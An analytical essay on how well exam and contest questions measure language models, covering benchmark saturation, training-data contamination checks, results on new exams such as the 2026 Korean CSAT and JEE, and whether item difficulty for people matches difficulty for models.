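*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 130 problems from four contests that ask only for final answers. GPT-5 averaged 91.3%, Grok 4 Fast averaged 90.6% and Grok 4 averaged 90.4%. On the two contests with human results, the top 1% of entrants scored 84.4% on the AIME and 66.8% on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. Models released before September 2024 scored under 10% on the tournament's 2025 problems. Balunovic and colleagues warned that contests of this kind might become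 saturated "possibly as early as 2026", and that few annual contests are hard enough to replace them.

Their error margins show why this is a problem. With four attempts at each of 130 problems, GPT-5 gave 520 answers. If each answer has the same chance p of being right, the 95% margin on its score is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N) = 1.96 × √(0.9125 × 0.0875/520) ≈ 0.024

The margin of uncertainty is 2.4 percentage points, while the top three models were within one point of each other. The true uncertainty about new problems is larger, because four attempts at the same problem are not four independent tests. Uncertainty is also greater with fewer questions. On a thirty-question paper, models that get 97% and 99% right differ by about half a question. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

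The warning proved right. In 2026, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* that MathArena had retired all its competition sets "due to saturation and contamination concerns". The nine retired sets include AIME 2026, held that February, and the 2026 US olympiad, where contestants write proofs. They also include Apex, twelve contest problems that MathArena had picked because none of the models it tried in August 2025 could solve them. MathArena now takes its questions from new research papers and keeps replacing old questions with new ones.

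Saturation explains better than contamination why MathArena gave up contests altogether. Contamination affects old exam papers, so MathArena originally dealt with it by using the new papers that contests supply each year. Next year's AIME will also be new, but it probably won't be much harder, so it is unlikely to solve saturation.

Developers have made a similar change in their own reports. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) surveyed the published scores of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max and found none on MMLU or MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. They caution that developers may leave out a benchmark because of its cost or to present their model favourably, so an omission does not prove saturation.

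The scores of Sarvam-105B, a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI, make saturation a plausible explanation. It got 98.6% on MATH-500, so no rival could beat it by more than 1.4 points. But other models beat it by much more on two other tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it got 78.7% against 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many subjects, it got 11.2% with tools against 64.7% for Claude Opus 5.

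### Where exam papers still separate models

A test that is too easy for the best models may still be useful for weaker ones, which many people use because they are cheap or can run on their own computers. PhysicsWallah, an Indian coaching company, considers the leading models too expensive for answering the millions of questions it receives from its students.

The company therefore built a model of its own, called Aryabhata 2. Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Aryabhata 2*, started from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. They trained it by rewarding right answers that came with a suitably detailed explanation, using about 100,000 questions from the company's bank of 1.78 million. They then compared it with seven other small or cheap models on text-only questions from JEE and from NEET, the entrance exam for Indian medical schools. The scores are the percentage of right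 answers, averaged over four attempts, with no negative marking:

| Model | JEE Advanced 2025 (63 questions) | NEET 2025 (150) | JEE Main 2025 (1,254) | JEE Main, January 2026 (557) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8 | 90.0 | 87.3 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 93.7 | 87.3 | 87.1 | 95.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 90.9 | 84.0 | 82.9 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 90.5 | 86.0 | 84.9 | 97.3 |
| Aryabhata 2 | 86.5 | 84.7 | 87.8 | 93.0 |
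| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.1 | 85.3 | 85.6 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 84.1 | 82.3 | 78.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 92.5 |

These models' scores on JEE Advanced span 19 points, mostly because of differences in physics and chemistry. In mathematics the lowest score was 87.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered everything correctly. Physics scores ranged from 50% to 91.6%, but the section had only twelve questions, so the gap is five questions. On the January 2026 JEE Main, seven of the eight models scored above 92%, which suggests this exam will soon be too easy even for small models.

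The exams separate strong models from weak ones better than they rank models of similar strength. Rastogi and colleagues rank Aryabhata 2 first among the open models, with an average of 88.95% against 88.55% for Qwen3-30B. Their average weights every question equally, and nearly nine in ten questions come from JEE Main. If the four exams are weighted equally instead, Qwen3-30B leads by 89.7% to 88.0%. Aryabhata 2 has a clearer advantage in token use, at about 2,100 per answer, against 4,600 for Qwen3-30B and 5,300 for the model it started from.

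The training also raised some scores much more than others. Aryabhata 2 scored nine points higher than GPT-OSS-20B on JEE Advanced and four points higher on GPQA, but the same on AIME. This supports the validity critics, because a model's score on one hard exam rose considerably while its score on another stayed the same. This hardly matters for PhysicsWallah, since its students ask about questions like those in JEE and NEET.

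### Where the three views part

Those who value exam questions, those who doubt their validity for models and those who think models have outgrown them disagree on five questions of fact:

- Have the models seen the questions or close copies before, so that a right answer may come from memory?
- Are the questions that people find hard also hard for models, so that success on them implies success on easier ones?
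- Does a right final answer show sound reasoning, or can a model reach it by guesswork or a faulty argument?
- Does a mark mean nearly enough the same for a model as for a candidate that one can rank them together?
- Do the models that do best in exams also do best at other work?

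## Have the models seen the questions before?

A model that correctly answers a question from an old exam may have memorized the answer from its training data instead of working it out, so a right answer alone does not show that the model can solve the problem.

### How past papers get into training data

Most simply, a model's training data may contain copies of the questions. Arora and colleagues noted that several websites offer JEE questions with full solutions, and that any benchmark built from competitive exams has the same problem. People also post whole benchmarks with their official solutions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspect that popular mathematics tests got into the training data of some of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models this way.

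Developers also use contest problems, whose short answers are easy to check, in the later training that rewards right answers. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) gathered 135 problems from the 2022 to 2026 AIMEs and found that 53 were also among its training problems, which came from a public collection called DAPO. *Seirênes* (2026) warns that its training problems may include some from AIME 2024.

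Near-duplicates are harder to catch. A filter that looks for matching text will miss a question that someone has reworded or given new numbers.

Developers can contaminate a test without training on its questions, by using it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose ten versions can each solve half of all AIME-style problems, but not the same half. On a 30-question paper, the best of the ten will get about 64%, because that paper happens to include more of the problems it can solve. Real versions of one model overlap more in what they can solve, so the effect is usually smaller, but the chosen version will still tend to do worse on the next paper.

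### Asking a model to finish the question

Wu and colleagues tested for memorised questions by giving a model the first 60% of a problem and letting it continue. One problem in MATH-500 asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B saw only the opening words, which give no way to guess the number 2²⁴, but it wrote the rest of the question exactly and then gave the right answer, 7.

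The table shows how often two models reproduced the missing 40% word for word. AMC is the American contest that leads to AIME. LiveMathBench is a question set released in May 2025, after both models were released.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% |

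With 40% of the text of each problem missing, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the problems in MATH-500 but only 2% of those in LiveMathBench. Its training data clearly included much of MATH-500 and some of AIME 2024.

Some matches, however, are not evidence that a model has seen the problem before. Given the first 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed 10%, although both models were released before that contest. AIME problems often end with a stock phrase that asks for the sum of two numbers, so the last few words can be easy to predict.

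A model that can recite a question might have been able to solve it without having seen it before. Wu and colleagues looked for an effect of prior exposure on scores by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose, but on newly generated arithmetic problems it improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. They concluded that the random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers. This is plausible, but long arithmetic problems differ from the questions in MATH-500, so memory may not be the only reason for the difference in results.

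### Why researchers use newly sat exams

To rule out memorization, researchers usually test models on an exam held after the models were released. The examiners have already done the laborious part, which is writing original questions and keeping them secret until the day of the exam.

A private test set stays out of training data for longer, but outsiders cannot check the questions, and Balunovic and colleagues point out that its owners may give only some companies access. Changing the numbers or wording of old questions is easy, but the reasoning that solved the originals usually still works.

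New exams work as unseen tests only for a short time, because later models may have trained on the questions. *Seirênes* could use AIME 2025 to test a Qwen2.5 model released in September 2024, but needed AIME 2026 for Qwen3 models released in August 2025.

### MathArena's comparison of 2024 and 2025

If a model does better on an old paper than on a new one, it may have memorised the old one, or the new one may be harder. MathArena used the results of human contestants to separate the two:

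1. Run each model on the 2024 and 2025 editions of a contest.
2. Plot each model as a point, with its 2025 score along the bottom and its 2024 score up the side.
3. For each rank among human contestants, such as the top 10%, find the score that earned that rank in each year. Plot these pairs of scores and join them into a line.
4. Treat models well above the line as suspect, because their 2024 scores are higher than those of people who did equally well in 2025.

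Suppose a contestant needed 60% to reach the top 10% in 2024, but only 50% in 2025 because the paper was harder. A model that got 50% in 2025 should then have got about 60% in 2024. If it got 75%, that is 15 points more than expected. The raw difference between its two scores is 25 points, but ten of those come from the harder paper. A model that got 50% in 2025 and 62% in 2024 would give no cause to suspect that it had seen the 2024 questions.

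On the real AIME, many models were 10 to 20 points above the line. QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, was about 40 points above it and scored only 33.3% on AIME 2025. The gaps were much smaller on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Balunovic and colleagues attribute this to HMMT being less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

For a single model, a gap of ten points could be luck. With four attempts at each of 30 problems, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of about nine points, and the difference between two such scores has a margin of nearly 13. The number of models above the line is stronger evidence of contamination. But they all answered the same questions, and they could all be above the line without having seen the 2024 paper if it happened to suit models better than people. That could explain a gap the models share, but not why QwQ-Preview-32B's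 gap was at least twice as large as most. Contamination is the most likely explanation for that model's gap, and a likely one for part of the other gaps.

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to compare a model's scores on old and new exams without human scores for reference. A reasoning model whose training data ended in July 2024 got 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on AIME 2025. Most of the drop came from problems on which the model never settled on an answer, which happened far more often on the 2025 exam. When it did settle on one, it was right 90.3% of the time on the old problems and every time on the new ones.

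When the reasoning did not settle on old problems, the model gave the right answer 6.6% of the time. The paper attributes this to memorised answers, because the model got no such problems right on AIME 2025. These answers contributed only about 2.5 of the 58.5 points. But AIME 2025 had just 19 unsettled problems, and at a rate of 6.6% the model would have more than a one-in-four chance of getting them all wrong. On other old problems, memory could also have helped the reasoning to settle, which this comparison would not detect.

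### New papers with old questions

Even a new exam may contain old questions. Balunovic and colleagues used Deep Research, OpenAI's web search tool, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. They found similar problems already online for eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems, mostly on question-and-answer sites.

The first AIME problem, for example, is to find the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. In base b these numerals mean b + 7 and 9b + 7, and someone had already asked on Quora when b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since 9(b + 7) is 56 more than 9b + 7, b + 7 must divide 56. This leaves b = 21 and b = 49, whose sum is 70.

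Most of the eight were easier problems like this one, and Balunovic and colleagues do not think they affected the overall results. That is reasonable for strong models, which would have solved them anyway. But a few familiar problems could considerably raise the score of a weak model that solves only a handful. The search also used only one tool, so it may have missed other problems.

A company could also, in theory, update its model in the short gap between the contest and the test. MathArena tests too soon for this to be likely, since developers need much longer to train on new data. Internet access is a more immediate risk, because a model could look up the answers. In MathArena's current tests, Dekoninck and colleagues let models run code but keep them offline.

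### The Korean CSAT of November 2025

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) tested models on the entrance exam held on 13 November 2025 for admission in 2026. The exam's setters spend about 40 days beforehand in isolation, without phones or outside contact. Seven researchers copied out the questions by hand within two hours of their release and started the tests immediately.

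Each candidate answers 22 common questions and eight from one of three options (calculus, geometry, or probability and statistics). The models had to answer the common questions and all three options, 46 questions in total. Pyeon and colleagues chose 24 models from a public AIME 2025 leaderboard, so most were already known to be good at mathematics. All 24 were released before the exam.

The models received the questions as text without figures, as images of the page, or as text with the figures attached. The questions stayed in Korean, but the instructions were in either Korean or English, which made six conditions. Ten models could not read images and took only the two conditions without images. The table leaves out the results for text with figures, which differed on average from those for text alone by less than a point.

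| Model | Text, Korean | Text, English | Image, Korean | Image, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Codex | 100 | 97.8 | 100 | 97.8 |
| Grok 4 | 97.8 | 93.5 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 100 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 95.7 | 93.5 | 37.0 | 32.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.7 | 93.5 | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 95.7 | 93.5 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 93.5 | 95.7 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3 | 95.7 | 93.5 | 97.8 |
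| GPT-5 Nano | 89.1 | 93.5 | 67.4 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 89.1 | 93.5 | 97.8 | 84.8 |
| GLM 4.6 | 89.1 | 87.0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 87.0 | 91.3 | – | – |
| Qwen3 235B | 82.6 | 89.1 | 69.6 | 73.9 |
| MiniMax M2 | 82.6 | 97.8 | – | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 82.6 | 91.3 | – | – |
| Magistral Medium | 82.6 | 71.7 | – | – |
| Magistral Medium Thinking | 80.4 | 84.8 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4 | 73.9 | 71.7 | 67.4 |
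| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.4 | 82.6 | 67.4 | 65.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.4 | 76.1 | 69.6 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super | 80.4 | 80.4 | – | – |
| Kimi K2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.7 | 80.4 | 73.9 | 84.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.7 | 23.9 | 43.5 | 65.2 |

Pyeon and colleagues describe these scores as exam points scaled to 100, but the numbers match the percentage of the 46 questions each model got right. One question is worth 2.2 points, and each model had one attempt per condition, so small differences mean little. The only perfect scores were GPT-5 Codex's in four of the six conditions and GPT-5's in one.

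Images lowered the average score by about ten points, and Grok 4's fell by nearly half. Llama 4 Maverick did much better with images than with text, which suggests that something other than mathematics went wrong in its text runs. MiniMax M2 got seven more questions right when the instructions were in English.

Models did worst on the questions worth the most points. With text and Korean instructions, they averaged 93 to 97 on questions worth two or three points and 71 on those worth four. They averaged 91 on multiple-choice questions and 68 on those without options, but most of the hardest questions have no options, so the format may not explain the gap. They scored lowest in calculus (77.7) and geometry (79.2), and highest in probability and statistics (84.7).

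Four models also exceeded the time limit, which Pyeon and colleagues had scaled up from the candidates' 100 minutes to 152 for the longer set. Kimi K2 Thinking took more than nine hours, and its score fell from 82.6 to 12.5 when only the answers it gave in time counted.

This is good evidence that the best models of late 2025 could do the exam without having seen it. Pyeon and colleagues say they ruled out any leak. That is fair for the exam itself, but they do not report searching for similar older questions. They also used the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards questions to many companies' models and sometimes runs weaker versions of them. If anything, this would have lowered the scores.

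### JEEBench's checks

Arora and colleagues used mostly old exam papers, so they looked for signs of contamination in several ways. They searched C4, a public collection of web text, for 50 of their physics and chemistry questions and found no long matches. They also gave GPT-4 the beginnings of the same 50 questions and asked it to complete them. It never produced details it could not have guessed, such as the numbers or answer options.

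They then searched the index of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers often use for training, for sites with worked JEE solutions. They found solutions to 30 of the 515 questions, about 6%. Excluding those questions lowered GPT-4's average only from 0.350 to 0.347. GPT-4 scored higher on those 30, at 0.392, but 19 were chemistry questions, its best subject, and 11 were mathematics. Its usual averages in the two subjects would give about 0.40 for that mix, so there is no sign that the online solutions helped.

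The last check used the 2023 paper, which candidates sat on 4 June 2023, after OpenAI had released GPT-4. With a vote over eight answers, GPT-4 averaged 0.338 on this paper and 0.396 on the older ones. Memorising some of the older questions could explain the gap, but the 2023 paper may also have been harder than the average of the other years, which included the easy 2017 paper. Arora and colleagues did not compare candidates' marks from year to year, a comparison MathArena later made for AIME, so they could not separate the two explanations. The gap could also be due to chance, since an average over the 65 usable questions from 2023 has a margin of error of about 0.11 either way.

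This evidence suggests that memorization added little to GPT-4's score on JEEBench. It is weaker for later models, because their developers have had years to collect the same exam papers and JEEBench itself.

### How much memory can explain

Memorization can explain a large part of some scores on well-known old exams. It may have added about 40 points to QwQ-Preview-32B's score on AIME 2024, and at most 10 to 20 points to the scores of many other models. A five-point lead on AIME 2024 is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

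Prior exposure to the questions explains much less of the best models' scores on new exams. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, got 81.7% on AIME 2025 two months later. GPT-5 Codex got full marks on a CSAT paper that did not exist when OpenAI released the model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to full marks on the July 2026 physics olympiad. Both were also older than the exam, since Dekoninck and colleagues had used them to build their June question set. GPT-5.5's 97% on AIME 2026 is weaker evidence, because Dekoninck and colleagues do not say whether the model came out before that contest.

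The results are similar for smaller models. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-20B in August 2025, so it could not have seen the January 2026 JEE Main papers, yet Rastogi and colleagues found that it scored 13 points higher on them than on the 2025 papers. The newer papers were probably easier for it, but a model that depended on remembered answers should have had trouble with them. Dekoninck and colleagues likewise find that models almost always score about the same on MathArena's sets of questions from recent research papers, whether the sets date from before or after the model's release.

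Testing a model on a new exam does not rule out the benefit of practice. The model may have trained on forty years of AIME problems, far more than most contestants work through. Contestants also practise on past papers, and this isn't considered cheating. But such practice may help much less with problems that don't look like AIME problems.

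## Are the questions that are hard for people hard for models?

A candidate who scores 60% on an entrance exam has usually got most of the easy questions right and lost marks mainly on the hard ones. A teacher who knows the paper can therefore tell roughly what the candidate can do from the score. This works for a model only if questions that are harder for people are also harder for the model. If a model's mistakes can fall anywhere on the paper, a score of 60%, or even 90%, does not show that it can answer the questions most school leavers find easy.

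### What the Rasch model predicts

Examiners usually measure item difficulty, how hard one question is, by the share of candidates who get it right. But that share also depends on who sat the exam. The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, separates the two by placing candidates and questions on a single scale. The chance that a candidate of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is:

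P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Here e is about 2.718, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability θ and difficulty b. When the two are equal, e⁰ is 1 and the chance is 1/2, or 50%. The chance rises to 2.718/3.718, or 73%, when ability is one unit above difficulty, and falls to 0.368/1.368, or 27%, when it is one unit below.

For a paper of five questions, the formula gives these chances:

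| Candidate | b = −2 | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 2.5 of 5 |
| θ = 1 | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 3.3 of 5 |
| θ = 4 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 88% | 4.8 of 5 |

Every candidate does worse as the questions get harder, but the strongest does only slightly worse. A candidate with an ability of 6 would have an almost 100% chance of answering the easiest question correctly and a 98% chance on the hardest. Such a candidate would finish most papers without a mistake, so their answers would not show which questions were harder.

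Even a strong candidate's mistakes are informative. The formula implies that P/(1 − P) = e^(θ − b), so ability cancels out when one compares two questions for the same candidate. If someone answers the easiest and hardest questions in the table and gets exactly one right, the odds that it was the easy one are e^(2 − (−2)), or about 55 to 1, whatever the candidate's ability. A model that often fails easy questions and solves hard ones therefore does not fit the formula, however high its total score. People don't fit it perfectly either, since a pupil who missed the lessons on probability may fail an easy probability question.

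### The Gaokao of June 2024

In *GAOKAO-EVAL*, Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) argued that models don't follow this pattern. They gave that year's Gaokao papers to models released before the exam, including GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, so none could have trained on the questions. The 54 experienced Gaokao examiners who marked the written answers did not know they came from models. At least three teachers reviewed each question, and the final mark was the average of their marks.

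The models' marks barely fell as the questions got harder. They scored about as well on the last question of a paper as on the first, although the last was much harder. Their marks also varied widely between questions of similar difficulty. Some failures were on simple tasks, as when one model was asked for a brief summary and copied out the whole passage.

To measure the mismatch, Lei and colleagues compared the marks with a Rasch curve and calculated R-squared, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a curve that does no better than predicting the average mark for every question. R-squared was about −0.2, so the curve did worse than the average. This can happen because the formula fixes how steeply marks should fall as questions get harder. If the marks hardly fall at all, a flat line fits better.

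The fit improved with a different measure of difficulty, the amount of reasoning that OpenAI's o1 wrote for each question. R-squared rose to 0.10, which still leaves nine tenths of the variation unexplained. Using this measure also changes the question, since the length of o1's reasoning is evidence of what is hard for a model, not for a person.

A serious weakness of the study is that it estimated human difficulty without using candidates' results. Lei and colleagues combined annotators' ratings with Elo, a method from chess that turns pairwise comparisons into a ranking, and models helped make the comparisons. The ratings agreed closely with experts' judgements, with a correlation of up to 0.94. But Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* that such judgements tend to agree only moderately with how candidates actually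 do.

Other features of the study could have hidden a real link with difficulty. Some models received only the text of questions with images, so they could fail an easy question because they couldn't see the diagram. Difficulty must also be in the Rasch formula's own units. If the ratings were on a different scale, the curve would be too steep or too shallow even for people.

Lei and colleagues add that markers disagreed about the models' answers, giving inconsistent scores in over 32% of cases. But they count a score as inconsistent if it is more than one standard deviation from the average, and about 32% of scores in any bell-shaped distribution are that far out.

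Ceiling effects also limit this kind of analysis. As the Rasch table shows, a strong enough candidate scores near 100% on easy and hard questions alike, so marks no longer correlate with difficulty. The missing correlation would not show that a model finds different questions hard than people do. The ceiling matters less for the models of 2024, which still made many mistakes, than for their successors.

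### Comparisons with candidates' results

Several later studies used difficulty figures from real test takers. They report correlations, which are 1 when two measures rise together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one falls as the other rises.

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested 18 open models on 549 questions from a US national assessment and 504 from Cambridge reading exams for learners of English. They checked whether models gave the right option a higher probability on questions that more people had answered correctly. The correlation was strongest on reading questions for intermediate learners, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 across the models. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds it was negative, so models tended to give the right option a higher probability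 on questions that children found harder. Larger models did not have clearly higher correlations, although their probabilities for the four options were closer to the shares of people who chose each one. The models had to answer with a single letter, without any working, so the results may not apply to reasoning models.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models four tests: the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), Cambridge reading questions, and the two parts of the SAT. They used the Rasch model to rank the questions by difficulty for the models as a group, then compared this ranking with the human one. In the table, "nearly all" means at least nine in ten models, and "hard" and "easy" mean the hardest and easiest thirds of questions for people.

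| Test | Questions | Correlation with human difficulty | Questions nearly all models solved | Hard questions nearly all models solved | Easy questions most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

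These correlations are low mainly because many questions that people find hard were easy for nearly every model. The last column shows that hardly any questions were easy for people but answered wrongly by most of the models.

Human difficulty mattered least on the medical exam, where nearly all the models solved 70% of the hard questions, almost the same share as for the exam as a whole. A likely reason is that many of these questions test facts that students find hard to remember, and models have read far more medical text than any student. In SAT mathematics, the models did much worse on the hard questions than on the test as a whole, so human difficulty was a better guide to what models found hard.

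There are two reasons for caution. First, the group ranges from Llama 2 7B, an old model that got 23% of the SAT mathematics questions right, to GPT-5, which got 92%, so the combined order is weak evidence about the few questions GPT-5 failed. Second, although it was rare for most of the models to fail the same easy question, each could still have failed a few different ones.

In other studies, models did clearly worse on questions that people judged harder. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 75.9% of the questions in the tier physicians rated easiest and 47.3% in the hardest. The models that Pyeon and colleagues tested on the Korean CSAT did far worse on four-point questions than on those worth two or three. However, physicians rated the clinical questions and the CSAT's setters decided the points,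 so neither measure of difficulty comes from candidates' results.

*RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link in contest-style mathematics. The study gave 2,000 problems to 35 models and grouped the problems by rated difficulty. The correlation between the rating and the models' average accuracy at each level was −0.52, negative because accuracy tended to fall as difficulty rose. The reported figures are consistent with ten levels, with the harder level having the lower accuracy in 34 of the 45 possible pairs. For individual problems, the correlation between the rating and the share of models that failed was only 0.34, so the rating is a poor guide to whether a particular problem will be hard for models.

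This again doesn't compare models with contestants. The ratings follow a scale that people devised for contest problems, but the automatic rating method relies on language models, so some of the mismatch may come from bad ratings.

Li, Xu and colleagues also show that changes in wording that make no difference to people can affect a model's answer. One example asks for the number of games in a table-tennis tournament that has twice as many right-handed players as left-handed ones. The rewritten version calls the numbers of right- and left-handed players R and L and states that R = 2L, which if anything saves the solver a step. Qwen2.5-72B solved the original but not the rewritten version. However, the originals in this part of the study came from known contests, so the model may have remembered the original answer.

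### Judging difficulty is a different task

Researchers have also asked models to estimate how hard questions are for people, which is different from how hard the questions are for the models themselves. A teacher may be able to solve every problem on an exam and still misjudge which ones a class will struggle with.

In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) had ten models rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared the ratings with official difficulty figures based on candidates' answers. Every model underestimated the difficulty, most by about one point and OpenAI's o3 by about three. Adding a constant to a model's ratings corrects this but leaves their order unchanged, and the best correlation with the official order was only 0.37. Giving every question the average difficulty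 would have produced a smaller typical error than any model's ratings did. The models worked from English translations, with figures described in words, which probably made the task harder.

More capable models can be worse at judging how hard a question is. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked models to label reading and writing questions from a US college admission test as easy, medium or hard. GPT-4.1 recognised 43% of the hard questions in the test set, and GPT-5.4 recognised about 5%. GPT-5 recognised none and labelled more than half of them easy. A much smaller language model, trained on questions with known difficulty, did better overall than any of the general-purpose models.

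These findings matter to anyone who wants to use a model to write exams, but they don't show that models fail easy questions. Li, Chen and colleagues compared each model's difficulty ratings with its own mistakes and found that the ratings were a poor guide to which questions it failed. On average, a model rated a question it failed as harder than one it solved 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 reached 67%.

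They also claim that the models' ratings match the human order of difficulty better than their answers do. The reported figures support this only for the better raters. Averaged over the four tests, the correlation with human difficulty is 0.28 for both the models' answers and the average model's ratings.

Getting a model to imitate a struggling pupil is harder still. When Li, Chen and colleagues told models to answer as a weak student, their accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. Zhou and colleagues had more success with 15 fraction problems that 536 pupils had answered. When they asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to predict a typical pupil's answers, the resulting order of difficulty had a correlation of only 0.24 with the pupils' order. When they specified which of five skills each imaginary pupil had mastered, the correlation rose to between 0.86 and 0.90. Those instructions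 largely determine where the mistakes will fall, so the improvement doesn't show which problems are hard for the model itself.

### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

The 2025 IMO reversed the order of difficulty seen in people. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, examined the exam's problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated problems 1 to 6 at 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50, where 5 is easy by olympiad standards and 50 is "brutal".

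At the 2025 IMO, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the first five problems, enough for a gold medal, and failed the sixth. This appears to match the human order of difficulty, but it is weak evidence because of the mix of problems. An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, while this one had five easy or medium problems and one very hard one. No problem was rated between 25 and 50 on Chen's scale, so the models' limit could be anywhere in that range. Google's earlier system AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, though it failed another rated 35, and the 2025 results can't show whether the newer models had caught up with it.

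The reversal appeared when MathArena tested publicly available models released before the contest. None solved problem 1, the easiest for people. But the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved problem 3, the hardest of the five easy or medium problems, when given several attempts.

Problem 1 is about a triangular grid of points with n points along each side. Together, n straight lines must pass through every point, and the solver has to find how many of them can be parallel to none of the triangle's sides. The answer depends on noticing that a line that doesn't run along a side meets the boundary in at most two places, so n such lines can cover at most 2n boundary points. The boundary has 3n − 3 points, which is more than 2n once n is 4 or larger, so at least one line must run along a side. Removing that line and its points leaves the same problem for a smaller triangle, and repeating this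 reduces the problem to n = 3.

A person who draws the triangle can see that removing a side leaves a smaller triangle. According to Epoch AI, even the experimental models that solved the problem needed paragraphs of algebra for this step. Epoch AI attributes this to a lack of spatial intuition, a plausible guess that fits the low marks of other models in optics and stereochemistry. Problem 3, by contrast, gives a condition that holds for all positive whole numbers. Substituting different numbers, especially primes, leads more or less directly to the solution, and models are good at pursuing an obvious approach for a long time.

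Six problems are still a very small sample. A model that can solve exactly half of all such problems would get between one and five right on 97% of papers. With so few problems, the experimental models' result is also weak evidence of a human-like order of difficulty, because a model that misses one problem at random has a one-in-six chance of missing the hardest. The effects of subject and difficulty are hard to separate too. The paper's only two combinatorics problems were the easiest and the hardest, so a general weakness in combinatorics would look like a disagreement with people about difficulty. The difficulty ratings are the opinion of only one expert, though a well-informed one.

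### Reversals in the models of 2026

Models in 2026 still fail some questions that people find easy, but they fail more often on questions that people find hard. The best recent evidence comes from word puzzles, not exams. In *The Shared Word*, Van Noord and Voors (2026) gave models 200 puzzles in which three clues point to different meanings of one Dutch word. Three people also attempted each puzzle. All three solved it in 57 cases, and none of them did in 43.

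The table compares the models' scores on these two groups. The last column converts the gap into units of the Rasch scale, where θ − b is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). This conversion is approximate because it uses group averages.

| Model | Nobody solved | All three solved | Gap in points | Gap in Rasch units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 31.8% | 78.1% | 46.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without reasoning | 46.5% | 87.4% | 40.9 | 2.1 |
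| GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning | 63.2% | 93.3% | 30.1 | 2.1 |
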